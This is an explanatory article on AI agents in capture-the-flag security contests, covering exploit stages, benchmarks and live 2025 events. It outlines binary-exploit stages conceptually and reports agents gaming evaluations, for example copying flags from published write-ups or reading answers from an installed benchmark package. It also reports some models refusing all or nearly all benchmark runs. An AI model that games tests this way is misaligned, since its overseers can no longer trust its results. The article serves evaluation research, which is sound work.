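# How AI agents perform on chained exploitation in capture-the-flag competitions

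## Capture-the-flag competitions and the stages of an exploit

Capture the flag (CTF) is a computer-security competition in which players attack programs, websites or devices that the organisers have deliberately made vulnerable. A successful attack yields a secret string, the flag, which the player submits for points. The hacker conference DEF CON held the first widely known CTF in 1996, and universities, companies and hobbyist teams now run them year-round. Because a flag is either right or wrong, organisers can mark answers automatically, which makes the challenges convenient for testing language models as well as people. Researchers began building benchmarks from old competitions in 2023, and models have since entered live events. How much a solved challenge shows about the solver's ability depends heavily on the kind of challenge.

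### Formats, categories and scores

Most competitions follow one of two formats. In jeopardy, the organisers publish separate challenges, each worth points, and the team with the highest total wins. In attack/defense, every team receives a machine running the same vulnerable services. Teams try to steal flags from each other's machines while patching their own, and they lose points if a patch breaks a service. SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025), a player's account of the best-known attack/defense event, describes a game divided into short intervals called ticks, where every service gets new flags after each tick.

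In attack/defense competitions, teams can also copy a rival's exploit by finding it in the recorded traffic to their own machine and replaying it against other teams. The player's team did this for the first part of one challenge because nobody on it knew enough about audio modulation to write an exploit quickly. A captured flag in this format is therefore weaker evidence that the team worked out the attack itself.

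DEF CON uses both formats. Its qualifying round is jeopardy, and its final, which had twelve teams in 2025, is mainly attack/defense. The final also includes King of the Hill and LiveCTF. King of the Hill ranks teams over several rounds by the quality of their solutions, such as how short a program they can write under increasingly tight restrictions. LiveCTF is a knockout tournament of one-on-one matches on tasks that a top player should solve in under an hour.

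Jeopardy challenges fall into fairly stable categories. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 40 tasks from four competitions, uses six: cryptography, web security, reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), forensics, exploitation and miscellaneous. Exploitation, which players call "pwn", means taking control of a compiled program through a flaw such as memory corruption. The steps of an attack depend on each other most strictly in this category.

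Organisers often misjudge how hard a challenge will be, so many use dynamic scoring, in which a challenge loses value as more teams solve it. At the 38C3 CTF, hxp listed 833 points for a challenge with 3 solves, 769 for one with 4, 625 for one with 7 and 417 for one with 15. These points reflect only how many teams solved a challenge, so one can score high because it was hard, tedious or released late.

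Zhang and colleagues instead used first-solve time, the time the first human team took to solve the challenge during the competition. Their tasks range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The measure closely matched what agents could solve in 2024. Without hints, they solved most tasks with first-solve times of 11 minutes or less and none with longer times. It is less reliable for comparing tasks across competitions because each draws different players, and Zhang and colleagues hesitated to compare a 52-minute task from one competition with tasks from another. First-solve time also includes time when the strongest teams are working on other challenges. If teams use language models, a quick first solve may be the model's work, and the time is then no longer a human baseline.

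### Agents, harnesses and repeated attempts

Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The Cybench agent is a simple example. The model receives the task description and its last three exchanges, then writes a command. A Linux machine runs the command and returns the output. In runs without hints, the agent had 15 rounds to find the flag.

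The harness is the software around the model that does all this. It supplies the tools and memory, sets the budget and controls retries. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this agent harness from the evaluation harness, which assigns tasks and grades answers, and notes that a test of an agent always measures the model and harness together. The Cybench results support this on a small scale. With three attempts per task, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 17.5% of the tasks when it sent single commands and 10% when the harness gave it a live terminal session. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 17.5% to 20% with the same change. Out of 40 tasks, GPT-4o solved three fewer and Claude one more, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

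Agents also behave differently from run to run, and two measures account for this. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ. An agent with p = 0.75 has a pass@3 of about 98% and a pass^3 of about 42%. CTF results normally use pass@k, which is reasonable because a team needs the flag only once and a failed attempt usually uses up only time and computing.

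Across a set of challenges, pass@k is the share that the agent solves at least once in k attempts, so it depends on how p, the chance of success in one attempt, varies between challenges. Suppose one agent always solves the same half of the challenges and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance on every challenge. Both score 50% with one attempt. With ten attempts, the first still scores 50% and the second scores 99.9%. In Cybench, GPT-4o rose from 12.5% with one attempt to 17.5% with three, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 17.5% with either number.

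### Five stages of a binary exploit

*Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?* (Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama) divides a pwn exploit into five stages: discovering the bug, proving it with a crash, leaking an address, building a primitive and reaching the goal. Jukebooox, a challenge from the 2025 DEF CON finals that SRLabs describes in detail, illustrates these stages. Players upload songs to a simulated jukebox, and one of the devices listening to it is a laptop that records the sound onto a simulated hard disk.

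In the discovery stage, the attacker finds a flaw and the conditions that trigger it. The laptop program contained a use-after-free flaw. Under certain conditions, it released the block of memory that described the disk, then kept using it. The team spotted the flaw quickly but could not trigger it. Triggering it required at least 16 failed disk writes, which the right sound could cause, just as vibration disturbs real hard disks. The team solved this problem with an audio file it had captured from a rival.

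A crash gives an attacker a reliable way to trigger a suspected bug and shows what the attacker controls. When the players filled the released block with their own data, the program tried to jump to an address made of that data and crashed. They had overwritten a function pointer, which stores the address of code the program was about to run. They could now make the program jump to any address they chose, but they didn't know where anything was in memory.

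The players used the address leak to locate a function in the standard C library that starts a command shell. The system loads that library at a random place on each run, but distances inside it stay the same, so one known address is enough to calculate the others. The memory allocator had left two addresses from the library in the released block. The laptop program used them as the location of the recorded sound, so a request to play back the recording returned the library's memory. Leaked addresses are useful only until the program restarts and the addresses change.

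A primitive is a repeatable ability that the attacker gains from the bug, such as reading or writing memory at a chosen location. The final stage can use it without triggering the bug again each time. Jukebooox required little work at this stage, because control of the function pointer and the leaked address were enough to make the program run a series of instructions already in the library. The goal was then to get a shell on the opponent's machine and use it to obtain the flag. In other challenges, the goal may be to gain administrator rights or escape a virtual machine.

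The stages do not always come in the same order. *From JavaScript to Kernel* (ptr-yudai, 2021) gives much the same sequence for most real exploits, but in the browser exploit it describes, a limited ability to read past the end of an array came before the leak and made it possible. Challenge authors can also remove a stage, such as the leak. *HITCON CTF 2022 -- Fourchain* (bruce30262) discusses a browser challenge in which the vulnerable program had functions that returned the addresses a player would need. In challenges that keep the leak, it is the stage at which the agents tested by Fujiwara and colleagues got stuck most often.

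### The protections that create the stages

Most of this work is necessary because of mitigations, which are protections that make it harder to gain control through a bug. On an unprotected system, an attacker could use a bug to write instructions into memory and jump straight to them.

Non-executable memory prevents the processor from running data as code, so the attacker has to reuse instructions already in the program and must know their addresses. A stack canary is a random value between a function's local data and its return address. The program checks it before the function returns and aborts if an overflow has changed it, so the attacker must learn the value or bypass the check. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) places libraries, stack and heap at new addresses on each run, and compiling the program as a position-independent executable (PIE) allows the system to move the main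 program as well. ASLR and PIE create the need for a leak stage, in which the attacker finds out the addresses the exploit needs. If a challenge author leaves PIE off, the program's own code stays at a known address, and some exploits then need no leak.

Heap hardening adds checks and disguised pointers to the memory allocator, making its records harder to forge or to corrupt unnoticed. A sandbox runs the exposed part of a program in a process with very few permissions, so an attacker who takes over that part still cannot open files or run commands. Since authors choose which protections to switch on, two challenges with the same bug can require very different amounts of work.

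### One step, one bug or several

An agent reported to have "solved a pwn challenge" may have done any of three things. A player solves a single-step challenge by recognising one flaw or trick and applying it. Some pwn challenges are single-step, such as an unprotected program with an unused function that prints the flag, where the player only has to redirect execution to that function.

A multi-stage exploit has several dependent stages, which often all use the same bug, as in Jukebooox. Most pwn challenges test the ability to write one. These exploits are not always very hard. For example, danielepusceddu tagged a write-up of a text-compression program from Google CTF 2021 with "overflow", "canary" and "multi-stage", and called the challenge "not difficult".

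A multi-vulnerability chain needs two or more separate bugs, usually because each bug gets past only one security boundary. CTF challenges typically demonstrate one self-contained skill, as Zhang and colleagues note, while real attacks sometimes link several vulnerabilities. However, an exploit that uses more bugs doesn't always have stages that depend more on each other. Zhang and colleagues' example task, MOTP, has two bugs: a password left in the files and a faulty comparison that lets a player skip the one-time code. Both are visible in the source code, and the player can use them without any value from the running program, so the stages depend on each other less than in many one-bug exploits.

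For Fullchain, a challenge in the qualifying round of Google CTF 2021, the organisers modified the Chrome browser in two places and added a faulty module to the Linux kernel. CTFtime's *Fullchain*, a write-up on a site that archives CTF challenges, confirms that players had to chain three exploits, one for each vulnerability, to get the flag. ptr-yudai, the first to solve the challenge, explains why the exploits had to follow a fixed order. Chrome handles web pages in a sandboxed process, the renderer, and leaves files and networking to a more privileged browser process. The second bug was in the browser process, and reaching it required an internal messaging interface that web pages cannot normally access. The player therefore had to exploit the renderer first, solely to change the setting that blocks access to that interface.

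Control of the browser process gave the attacker a shell as an ordinary user, and the kernel bug raised that user to administrator, who could read the flag. Both later exploits repeated the pattern of leak, primitive and control, with new addresses each time. The steps also interfered with each other. The new setting took effect only after a page reload, but the first exploit had damaged pointers that would have crashed the renderer during the reload, so ptr-yudai had to repair them first. ptr-yudai thought the bugs themselves were simple and left players free to concentrate on exploitation.

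CTFtime lists Fullchain at 326 points. *Google CTF 021 Writeup* (angmar2722) reports that in the same event, a challenge solved by 321 teams was worth 50 points and one solved by 32 teams was worth 249, which suggests that fewer than 32 of the 379 scoring teams solved Fullchain. Other events published solve counts for each part. At 0CTF 2020, 29 teams solved the renderer part, 7 solved the sandbox part and 2 completed the full chain (dmxcsnsbh, 2020, *0CTF TCTF 2020 Chromium series challenge*). Nspace and gallileo (2021) were on the only team, out of nearly 300, to finish all three parts of a series at HITCON CTF 2021. Limited time and the small number of teams with a browser specialist probably explain part of the drop in solves.

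Part of the difficulty of a chained exploit comes from connecting its stages. In the 2022 HITCON series, 25 teams solved the browser-engine challenge and 5 solved the sandbox challenge. A further challenge required a full exploit from the browser out of a virtual machine. To solve the engine challenge alone, a team only had to get the flag, and one team did so by loading the flag file into memory and reading it there. To build the chain, a team had to use the same bug to locate the browser's own code and overwrite the setting that guards the internal interface. Newer protections in the engine blocked the usual ways of doing both, and even bruce30262, who wrote the engine challenge, had to find another way to connect it to the next one.

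## Benchmarks built from past competitions

When a competition ends, researchers can package its challenges in containers (isolated software environments) and test any agent on the same set. Much of the published record comes from three such sets, InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench. In the first published tests of each set, models failed most of the tasks. By mid-2026 the strongest agents solved nearly all of Cybench, which draws on the hardest competitions of the three. Researchers disagree about how much of that rise reflects skill at exploitation, because old challenges have published solutions and a correct flag doesn't show how the agent got it.

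### Three sets and their first results

*InterCode* (2023) introduced a general method for testing models on interactive coding, in which a container runs the model's code and returns the output before the model tries again. InterCode-CTF applied this method to 100 tasks from picoCTF, a practice platform at high-school level. Zhang and colleagues note that the people who assembled the tasks needed an average of 3.5 minutes to solve each one. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 but struggled with tasks that needed several steps of investigation, as Milner, Shao and colleagues note in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026). Later scores do not always cover the same tasks. For example, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) fixed minor faults in the harness and excluded some tasks that were impossible to solve.

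Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024) moved up to university level in *NYU CTF Bench*, using challenges from CSAW, New York University's annual competition. They started with 568 challenges. Old challenges often depend on outdated software, so they checked them by hand and kept the 200 they confirmed were still solvable. These date from 2017 to 2023 and include 52 cryptography, 51 reverse-engineering and 39 pwn challenges. Their agent worked in a Linux container with debuggers and a library for writing exploits. On pwn and reverse-engineering tasks, it could also use a decompiler, which turns machine code back into something close to source code.

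Each model had five tries at each of the 200 challenges. Based on the percentages for each category, GPT-4 solved 10, while GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3 solved 8 each. Two open models, Mixtral and Llama 3, solved none. On pwn, GPT-4 solved 3 of 39 challenges, and no other model solved more than one. Giving up accounted for 38% of GPT-4's failures and 53% of Claude 3's.

Shao and colleagues also compared the models with human teams. Claude 3 would have scored 1,500 points in the 2022 final, above the median of 1,321 among 53 teams, but nothing in either round of 2023. Zhang and colleagues note that the 2023 challenges appeared after the model's training cutoff, which suggests that it had seen solutions to the older ones. The evidence is weak, because challenges were worth up to 500 points and a few solves could decide a score. GPT-4, by contrast, scored no points in 2022 and 300 in the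 2023 qualifying round, where the median team had 225.

OpenAI found similarly low performance on 172 tasks from high-school, collegiate and professional competitions. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, given ten attempts at each task, solved 19% of the high-school tasks, none of the collegiate ones and 1% of the professional ones. The model often began with a reasonable strategy and could correct mistakes in its code, but when the strategy failed, it often didn't switch to another.

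Zhang and colleagues built Cybench to include harder and more recent tasks. All 40 come from professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024, and each has a solution script that confirms it is solvable. Besides human first-solve times, they added subtasks, intermediate questions such as which file contains the flaw, so that an agent can earn partial credit. The eight models they tested scored from 5% (Llama 3 70B) to 17.5% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with one attempt and no hints.

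### Cybench near its ceiling

Two years later, agents could solve almost everything in the set. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) says the model scored 92.9% with one attempt per task and 97.0% with ten, up from 65.4% and 79.0% for Muse Spark 1.0. The same report lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 95.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 100%. Most of Muse Spark's improvement came on the harder tasks. Both versions solved nearly every easy task, but the success rate on the seven hardest rose from 27.5% to 76.1%. Meta now uses Cybench only to decide whether a model should go on to tests on real software.

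The score depended heavily on how many tokens (word fragments) the model could generate. A typical solve took about 20,000 tokens, while the hardest challenges took a median of 240,000 to 360,000. Meta recalculated the results under tighter limits, and at the lowest limit it plotted, about 10,000 tokens, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 35.4%.

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran an outside check in *Beyond Success Rate*, giving each model the same plain agent, with a command shell and Python, and stopping any attempt that reached a cost of $2.10. Over three runs of 39 Cybench tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 94.1%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model that anyone can download, solved 86.4%. A near-perfect score therefore doesn't require an elaborate agent or a large budget, at least with the right model.

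Some newer models did much worse on the same test because they refused to take part. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused in 106 of 117 runs and scored 9.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused in all 117. Kassianik and colleagues count a refusal as a failure, whereas Meta removes refusals before scoring. A low score for a recent public model may reflect its safeguards more than what it could do without them.

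Other results are consistent with this rise. In *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Alias Robotics, track a series of the company's specialised models. The May 2025 model solved 6 of 33 Cybench tasks and the January 2026 model solved 25, with three attempts and up to $40 per task. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published CTF results in February 2026. According to *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), the best models solved nearly all the institute's medium-to-hard challenges and, within a fixed token budget, a substantial share of the hardest ones it could construct.

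Scores are still much lower for weaker models and on other challenge sets. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that four open-weight models scored between 17% and 27% on Cybench, even with ten attempts per task. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026), Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues used 30 web challenges to re-examine claims of near-human performance. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, solved 19, about as many as the agents they had designed to solve such challenges. Both kinds of agent struggled with the same types of challenge, and Bouchari and colleagues conclude that current agents remain below human level.

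### What the scores show about binary exploitation

Cybench can show very little about pwn because, by Meta's breakdown, only 2 of its 40 tasks are in that category, compared with 16 in cryptography. Muse Spark 1.1 solved both pwn tasks on every attempt. Meta also tested the model on 198 public and private challenges, 42 of them in pwn. It solved 80.4% of the pwn challenges at the first attempt, up from 54.5% for the previous version. Its overall score was 89.9%, and the only category where it scored lower than in pwn was web security, at 78.6% on 17 challenges.

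The model scored 98.2% on the reverse engineering challenges in the same set, 18 points higher than on pwn. Pwn usually begins with the same kind of work, so the gap suggests that more of the remaining difficulty is in turning a flaw into control of the program. This is weak evidence, because the two groups of challenges may also differ in difficulty.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found a larger contrast in speed. They compared an earlier agent with human experts on 54 challenges and added up the average completion times in each category. Reverse engineering took the agent 9 minutes and people 4.8 days, while pwn took the agent more than 27 hours and people 21.5 hours. Cryptography was the only other category in which people were faster. The vendor was evaluating its own product, but it had no reason to exaggerate how slow the agent was on pwn.

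A solved pwn challenge may have required only one step. For example, target_practice, a 2023 challenge in NYU CTF Bench, asks for an address and jumps to it, and the program also contains a function that prints the flag. Non-executable memory and a stack canary were enabled, but neither blocks a jump to that function, and because PIE was off, the player didn't need to leak an address. Solving this challenge is therefore not evidence that an agent can chain stages.

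Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, an outside evaluation of the earlier Muse Spark, covers chaining on other tasks. The model handled well-known techniques reliably within a single, well-defined step but did not consistently combine such steps into a longer operation.

### Old challenges and live ones

Players publish write-ups after a competition, and these can raise a benchmark score without any gain in skill. A model may have learned the solution during training, which researchers call contamination, or an agent with web access may find it during the test. In 2024 Cybench had some protection against contamination, because nearly half its tasks were newer than the training data of almost every model tested. That protection no longer holds. The training data of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, extends into early 2025, after the last of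 Cybench's source competitions.

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) compared old challenges with ones that had no published solutions yet. Its system connects agents to a competition while it is still running. All the agents share one team account, so they don't fill the public scoreboard with extra teams. The system forwards only the first correct flag for each challenge to the organisers. It keeps a separate record for each agent, so one agent's success doesn't close the challenge to the others.

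GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash competed in five live online competitions in 2025. Each model ran in two harnesses, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, with three attempts per challenge and about $3 per attempt. The models also attempted 180 older challenges from NYU CTF Bench under the same conditions. The average score was 14.4% on the older challenges and 6.3% on the live ones. The best pairing, GPT-4.1 with EnIGMA, scored 19.4% on the older challenges and 9.7% on the live ones.

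The live percentages correspond to between 9 and 17 solves among 176 challenges, so each pairing's score is rough, but all six pairings did worse on the live challenges. The cause of the drop is less certain. CTFtime's ratings suggest that the two groups were about equally difficult, but the ratings cover whole competitions and are a coarse guide to individual challenges. Lee and colleagues say that they cannot separate difficulty from contamination and call their analysis suggestive. They also tested models that were already old by 2026, so the scores on NYU CTF Bench do not indicate how well the strongest current agents would do.

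Lee and colleagues tried to isolate contamination by adding a prompt instruction that told the agent to rely on its own reasoning and not to use pre-trained knowledge or direct information about the task. For two models in the D-CIPHER harness, solves on NYU CTF Bench fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. The researchers take this as a sign that recalled solutions had contributed to the original score. But a model cannot unlearn something on request, and the instruction may also have discouraged it from using ordinary security knowledge, so the test cannot show how many of the 14 lost solves came from memory.

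The evidence on web search is much more direct. When Lee and colleagues gave D-CIPHER a search tool, its score on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. They accepted searches for techniques and similar flaws, which human players also look up, and counted a run as cheating only if the agent relied on an existing solution to that challenge. The logs contained 71 such attempts. The agent copied the flag in 63 of them and followed a write-up in the other 8. In one run, it installed the benchmark's software package, which contained every answer, and read the flag from it.

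The higher scores amount to about 62 extra solves across the three models. There were enough cheating attempts to account for all of these, although some attempts may have failed or repeated an earlier one at the same challenge. At least part of the gain came from legitimate help with technique. On target_practice, for example, the agent with web search read a general guide to pwn and then found the flaw by examining the program.

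Lee and colleagues found miscellaneous and reverse-engineering challenges easier for every agent, and pwn, cryptography and forensics persistently hard. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* also rates pwn as a weak category across the three benchmarks, but rates cryptography and forensics as strong ones. The two papers agree only on pwn, and performance in the other categories seems to depend on the models and on the challenges in the set.

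### Tracing where a flag came from

Milner and colleagues examined how agents had obtained the flags they submitted. They ran six models on 240 challenges from InterCode-CTF, Cybench, a set from the training platform Hack The Box, and CTFTiny, a smaller benchmark by some of the same researchers. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2. Attempts that cost more than $3 counted as failed.

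The tool CTF-Abacus analyzes the trace of a run, which records the agent's commands, their output and the agent's written reasoning. It puts the steps in chronological order and labels each with a technique and an attack phase, such as information gathering or exploitation. It then finds where the flag first appeared, which may be in output from the challenge, in an outside source or only in the agent's own reasoning. A language model acting as judge identifies the first step, if any, that actually exploited the target.

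The tool classifies each flag by the order of these events. A flag taken from the target counts as a genuine solve if an exploit came first, and as exposed if the agent could read it without one. A flag from an outside source counts as looked up. When a flag appeared only in the agent's reasoning, human experts determined how the agent got it. In 115 of the 127 cases they reviewed, the agent had computed the answer, and in 9 it had recalled the answer from training.

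Of 1,435 attempts, 1,056 produced a correct flag. An observed attack preceded 72.9% of these flags, and experts judged that the models had worked out another 10.9% in their reasoning. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. The results differed widely between benchmarks. The table gives the median across the six models.

| Benchmark | Attempts that recovered the flag | Recovered flags with a demonstrated exploit |
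|---|---|---|
| Hack The Box | 87% | 81% |
| CTFTiny | 86% | 86% |
| InterCode-CTF | 79% | 64% |
| Cybench | 36% | 62% |

For InterCode-CTF, this means a typical strong model of 2026 captures flags at about twice GPT-4's original rate of 40%. It also means over a third of those flags came without a demonstrated exploit. Some of these captures were legitimate, because an agent can solve a simple puzzle in its reasoning without attacking anything.

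To check the labels, Milner and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol separately judge every usable attempt, so that any favouritism towards a judge's own model family could be noticed. Security researchers then judged a sample of 92 cases without seeing the tool's verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of its genuine-solve labels and 86.7% of its exposed-flag labels. If the disagreement rates were the same across the whole collection, about 50 genuine solves and 20 exposed flags would switch labels. The overall share of genuine solves would then fall by roughly three percentage points, which would not change the main result.

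The tool also had no reference solutions, which was a harder problem. It had to judge from the step alone whether a step was an exploit, and on a trivial challenge an exploit can look just like a shortcut. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that even a human reviewer cannot always tell them apart. A keyword search over the commands that produced the flags did not help either, marking 28.2% of those with a demonstrated exploit as suspicious and 29.0% of those without support.

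In the audit, 151 of the unsupported flags had been exposed and only 17 came from memory or an outside source. Careless packaging of challenges thus appears to cause more false solves than copied answers do, at least in this harness. But the audit detects contamination only when an agent recalls or copies the flag itself. If a model remembers the method from a write-up and then carries out the exploit, CTF-Abacus records a genuine solve, even though the run didn't test whether the agent could discover the attack unaided.

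### Why Cybench scores range from 36% to 92.9%

The median recovery rate of 36% on Cybench is far below Meta's 92.9% on nominally the same tasks. The strict audit does not explain the gap, because the 36% includes every correct flag, even those without a demonstrated exploit. If 62% of those flags had a demonstrated exploit, only about 22% of attempts ended in a genuine solve. The models, budget, harness and rules for refusals all differed. The results from Kassianik and colleagues help separate the effects of these differences, because three of the same models appear in both studies.

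| Source | Model | Budget per attempt | Refusals | Cybench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | Up to about 1 million output tokens | Removed | 92.9% |
| Meta | Claude Opus 4.8 | Not comparable | Removed | 95.0% |
| Kassianik and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | Failures | 94.1% |
| Kassianik and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | Failures | 76.2% |
| Kassianik and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.75 | Failures | 43.9% |
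| Milner and colleagues | Median of six models | $3 | Not comparable | 36% |

The choice of models could explain much of the gap. With six models, the median lies halfway between the third and fourth best scores, so the top two scores don't affect it. If GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had scored as they did for Kassianik and colleagues, and the best of the other three models had scored 28%, the median would still be 36%.

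Yet 28% seems low for the best of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.7 Max, given that the smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash reached 86.4% with a plain agent. DeepSeek V4 Pro would probably also have scored above 43.9% if its limit had been $3 instead of $0.75. The fourth model would then have to score even lower for the median to stay at 36%. So differences between models are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

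The $3 limit set by Milner and colleagues looks even less likely to be the main cause. GPT-5.5 spent an average of $0.36 per attempt in the plain agent, about an eighth of that limit. Budget matters for models that need longer to reach a solution. For example, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.1% within $0.80 and 86.4% within $2.10. Claude Opus 4.8 also had more to gain from a higher limit, which may explain part of the 19-point gap between its two scores in the table. Refusals explain little of that gap, since the model refused in only 5 of 117 runs.

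That leaves the harness and the environment in which the challenges ran. Milner and colleagues used D-CIPHER, in which a planner delegates tasks to other agents, while Kassianik and colleagues used a single agent in a simple loop. In Lee and colleagues' tests on NYU CTF Bench, D-CIPHER did worse than EnIGMA with all three models and had more infrastructure or execution failures. The extra agents may also use up a fixed budget faster. But D-CIPHER recovered 87% of the flags on the Hack The Box set, so it can't be generally unsuited to CTF challenges.

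Cybench had the lowest recovery rate and the lowest share of genuine solves, which may be partly due to faults specific to that benchmark. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target because its network name did not work and the agent found no challenge service on the local network. The agent then found the organisers' write-up on the web and copied the flag. An agent with no working target can only fail or take a shortcut, so faults of this kind would lower both figures. One run cannot show how common the fault was, and Cybench's longer tasks would have lowered the recovery rate anyway.

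The 36% is therefore a poor estimate of what the strongest models can do on Cybench. GPT-5.5's 94.1% in a plain agent with a smaller budget is better evidence, and it agrees with Meta's results. But a high score can include flags obtained without an attack. The clearest case is Robust CBC, the Cybench task that took the fastest human team almost 25 hours. All six models in the audit recovered its flag without carrying out the intended attack, because the flag was exposed. Across the audit, 31% of the Cybench flags had no support, or roughly 11% of attempts. If the same flags were exposed in other laboratories' copies, about a tenth of the attempts there could succeed without an exploit.

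## Agents in the live competitions of 2025

In a live competition, an agent works on new challenges under a time limit, usually ranked on the same scoreboard as human teams. Agents entered at least twelve CTFs in 2025, placing high in several but solving nothing in two of the hardest. Several of their best results came from events with little or no binary exploitation, so a high rank from that year is poor evidence that an agent could build an exploit in stages.

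### Claude's five entries

Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions in 2025, five CTFs and two network defence contests. The easiest CTF was picoCTF in March, which is aimed at high-school students but includes some expert-level challenges. Claude solved 32 of 41 and came 297th out of 10,460 teams. More than a third of those teams solved nothing, but Claude was also in the top 5% of the teams that solved at least one challenge. It progressed most slowly while a researcher was typing the challenges into a chat window, and did much better once it could use Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security tools.

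In the AI vs Human CTF the same month, Claude solved 19 of 20 challenges and placed 30th out of 161 teams. The competition ranked tied teams by speed, and the researcher responsible started Claude 32 minutes late. Measured from its own start, Claude kept pace with the fastest human team for about 17 minutes, partly because several copies of it were working on different challenges at once.

Airbnb invited about 180 teams from technology companies to its competition in June. Claude solved 13 of the 30 challenges in the first hour, which put it in fourth place. It solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th.

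Claude solved nothing at PlaidCTF in April, despite numerous attempts, and nothing in the DEF CON qualifier a week later. About 70% of the PlaidCTF teams also solved nothing, so Claude did no worse than the typical entrant. Because the scoring gives no partial credit, a zero could mean that Claude never found the bugs or that it found them and couldn't exploit them. These results are from early 2025, and by May 2026 an experienced player was arguing in *The CTF scene is dead* (2026) that the strongest models had broken the open CTF format.

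### The AI vs Human event

Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, organised the AI vs Human competition with Hack The Box to find out how well agents perform when many people try to get the most out of them. A single group of evaluators may miss a better way to use a model. The competition lasted 48 hours and had 20 challenges and $7,500 in prizes (Petrov and Volkov, 2025, *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*).

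All 20 challenges were in cryptography or reverse engineering, and teams could solve them without connecting to another computer. CTFtime lists the difficulty as very easy to medium. Palisade chose challenges that it expected AI to solve about half the time, based on tests of one of its older agents, React&Plan. That agent solved 14 in the competition, and four others each solved 19.

| Agent | Challenges solved | Rank |
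|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 |
| Palisade's Claude Code | 19 | 21 |
| FCT | 19 | 30 |
| imperturbable | 19 | 33 |
| Cyagent | 18 | 34 |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | 65 |
| Palisade's React&Plan | 14 | 66 |

Custom engineering made little difference to these results. CAI's developers spent about 500 hours on their harness, while the person behind imperturbable spent 17. Palisade gave an off-the-shelf copy of Claude Code a prompt about CTFs, and it finished one place behind CAI. The field may not have included the best commercial agents, because none of the nine security startups Palisade invited took part.

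Published counts of AI teams differ. Petrov and Volkov list seven agents from six teams, because Palisade ran two of them, and count 158 teams that solved at least one challenge. Anthropic counts eight AI teams among 161. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) also gives eight, and reports that five of them solved 19 challenges, compared with four in Palisade's list.

The most likely explanation is that Palisade's list leaves out one agent. FCT is almost certainly Anthropic's entry, since Palisade says it came from a leading AI lab and its score and rank match Claude's. It is third on Palisade's list, but Anthropic says Claude came fourth among the AI teams. The missing agent would be the fifth with 19 solves and would have finished between 22nd and 29th. None of the three accounts explains the small remaining difference in the total number of teams.

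Every agent failed the same challenge, which only about 14% of the human teams solved, the lowest rate for any challenge. Hack The Box suggests that solving it may have required inspecting a program's memory while it ran, or deciphering heavily disguised code. Both explanations are guesses, and the first would explain the agents' failure only if they could not run programs. That is doubtful for at least some of them, since Claude Code can execute commands.

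### A larger event and an estimate of task length

A week later, Palisade ran an AI track at Cyber Apocalypse, Hack The Box's annual open competition. The competition had 62 challenges in 11 categories and 8,129 registered human teams. Two AI teams entered a total of four agents. CAI solved 20 challenges and finished 859th, roughly in the top 10% of registered teams and the top 21% of teams that solved at least one challenge.

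Palisade's agents did much worse. Claude Code, which had solved 19 of 20 challenges the week before, solved 5 of 62, and the other two solved 3 and 2. About two-thirds of the challenges required contact with an external machine, and Palisade had not designed its harness for that. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of the models' ability, but they show how much the first event had helped agents by letting them do everything locally.

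CAI's final rank of 859th is also misleading. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), who built the agent, report in *Cybersecurity AI* that it was in 22nd place when they switched it off after three hours. Human teams had several days, and most of CAI's fall happened while it was not playing.

Petrov and Volkov used the Cyber Apocalypse results to estimate the length of the tasks agents could complete, with a method from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. The method uses the time people need for each task, and whether AI solved it, to fit a curve for AI's chance of success. That chance falls as the human time increases, and the human time at which it reaches 50% is the agents' time horizon.

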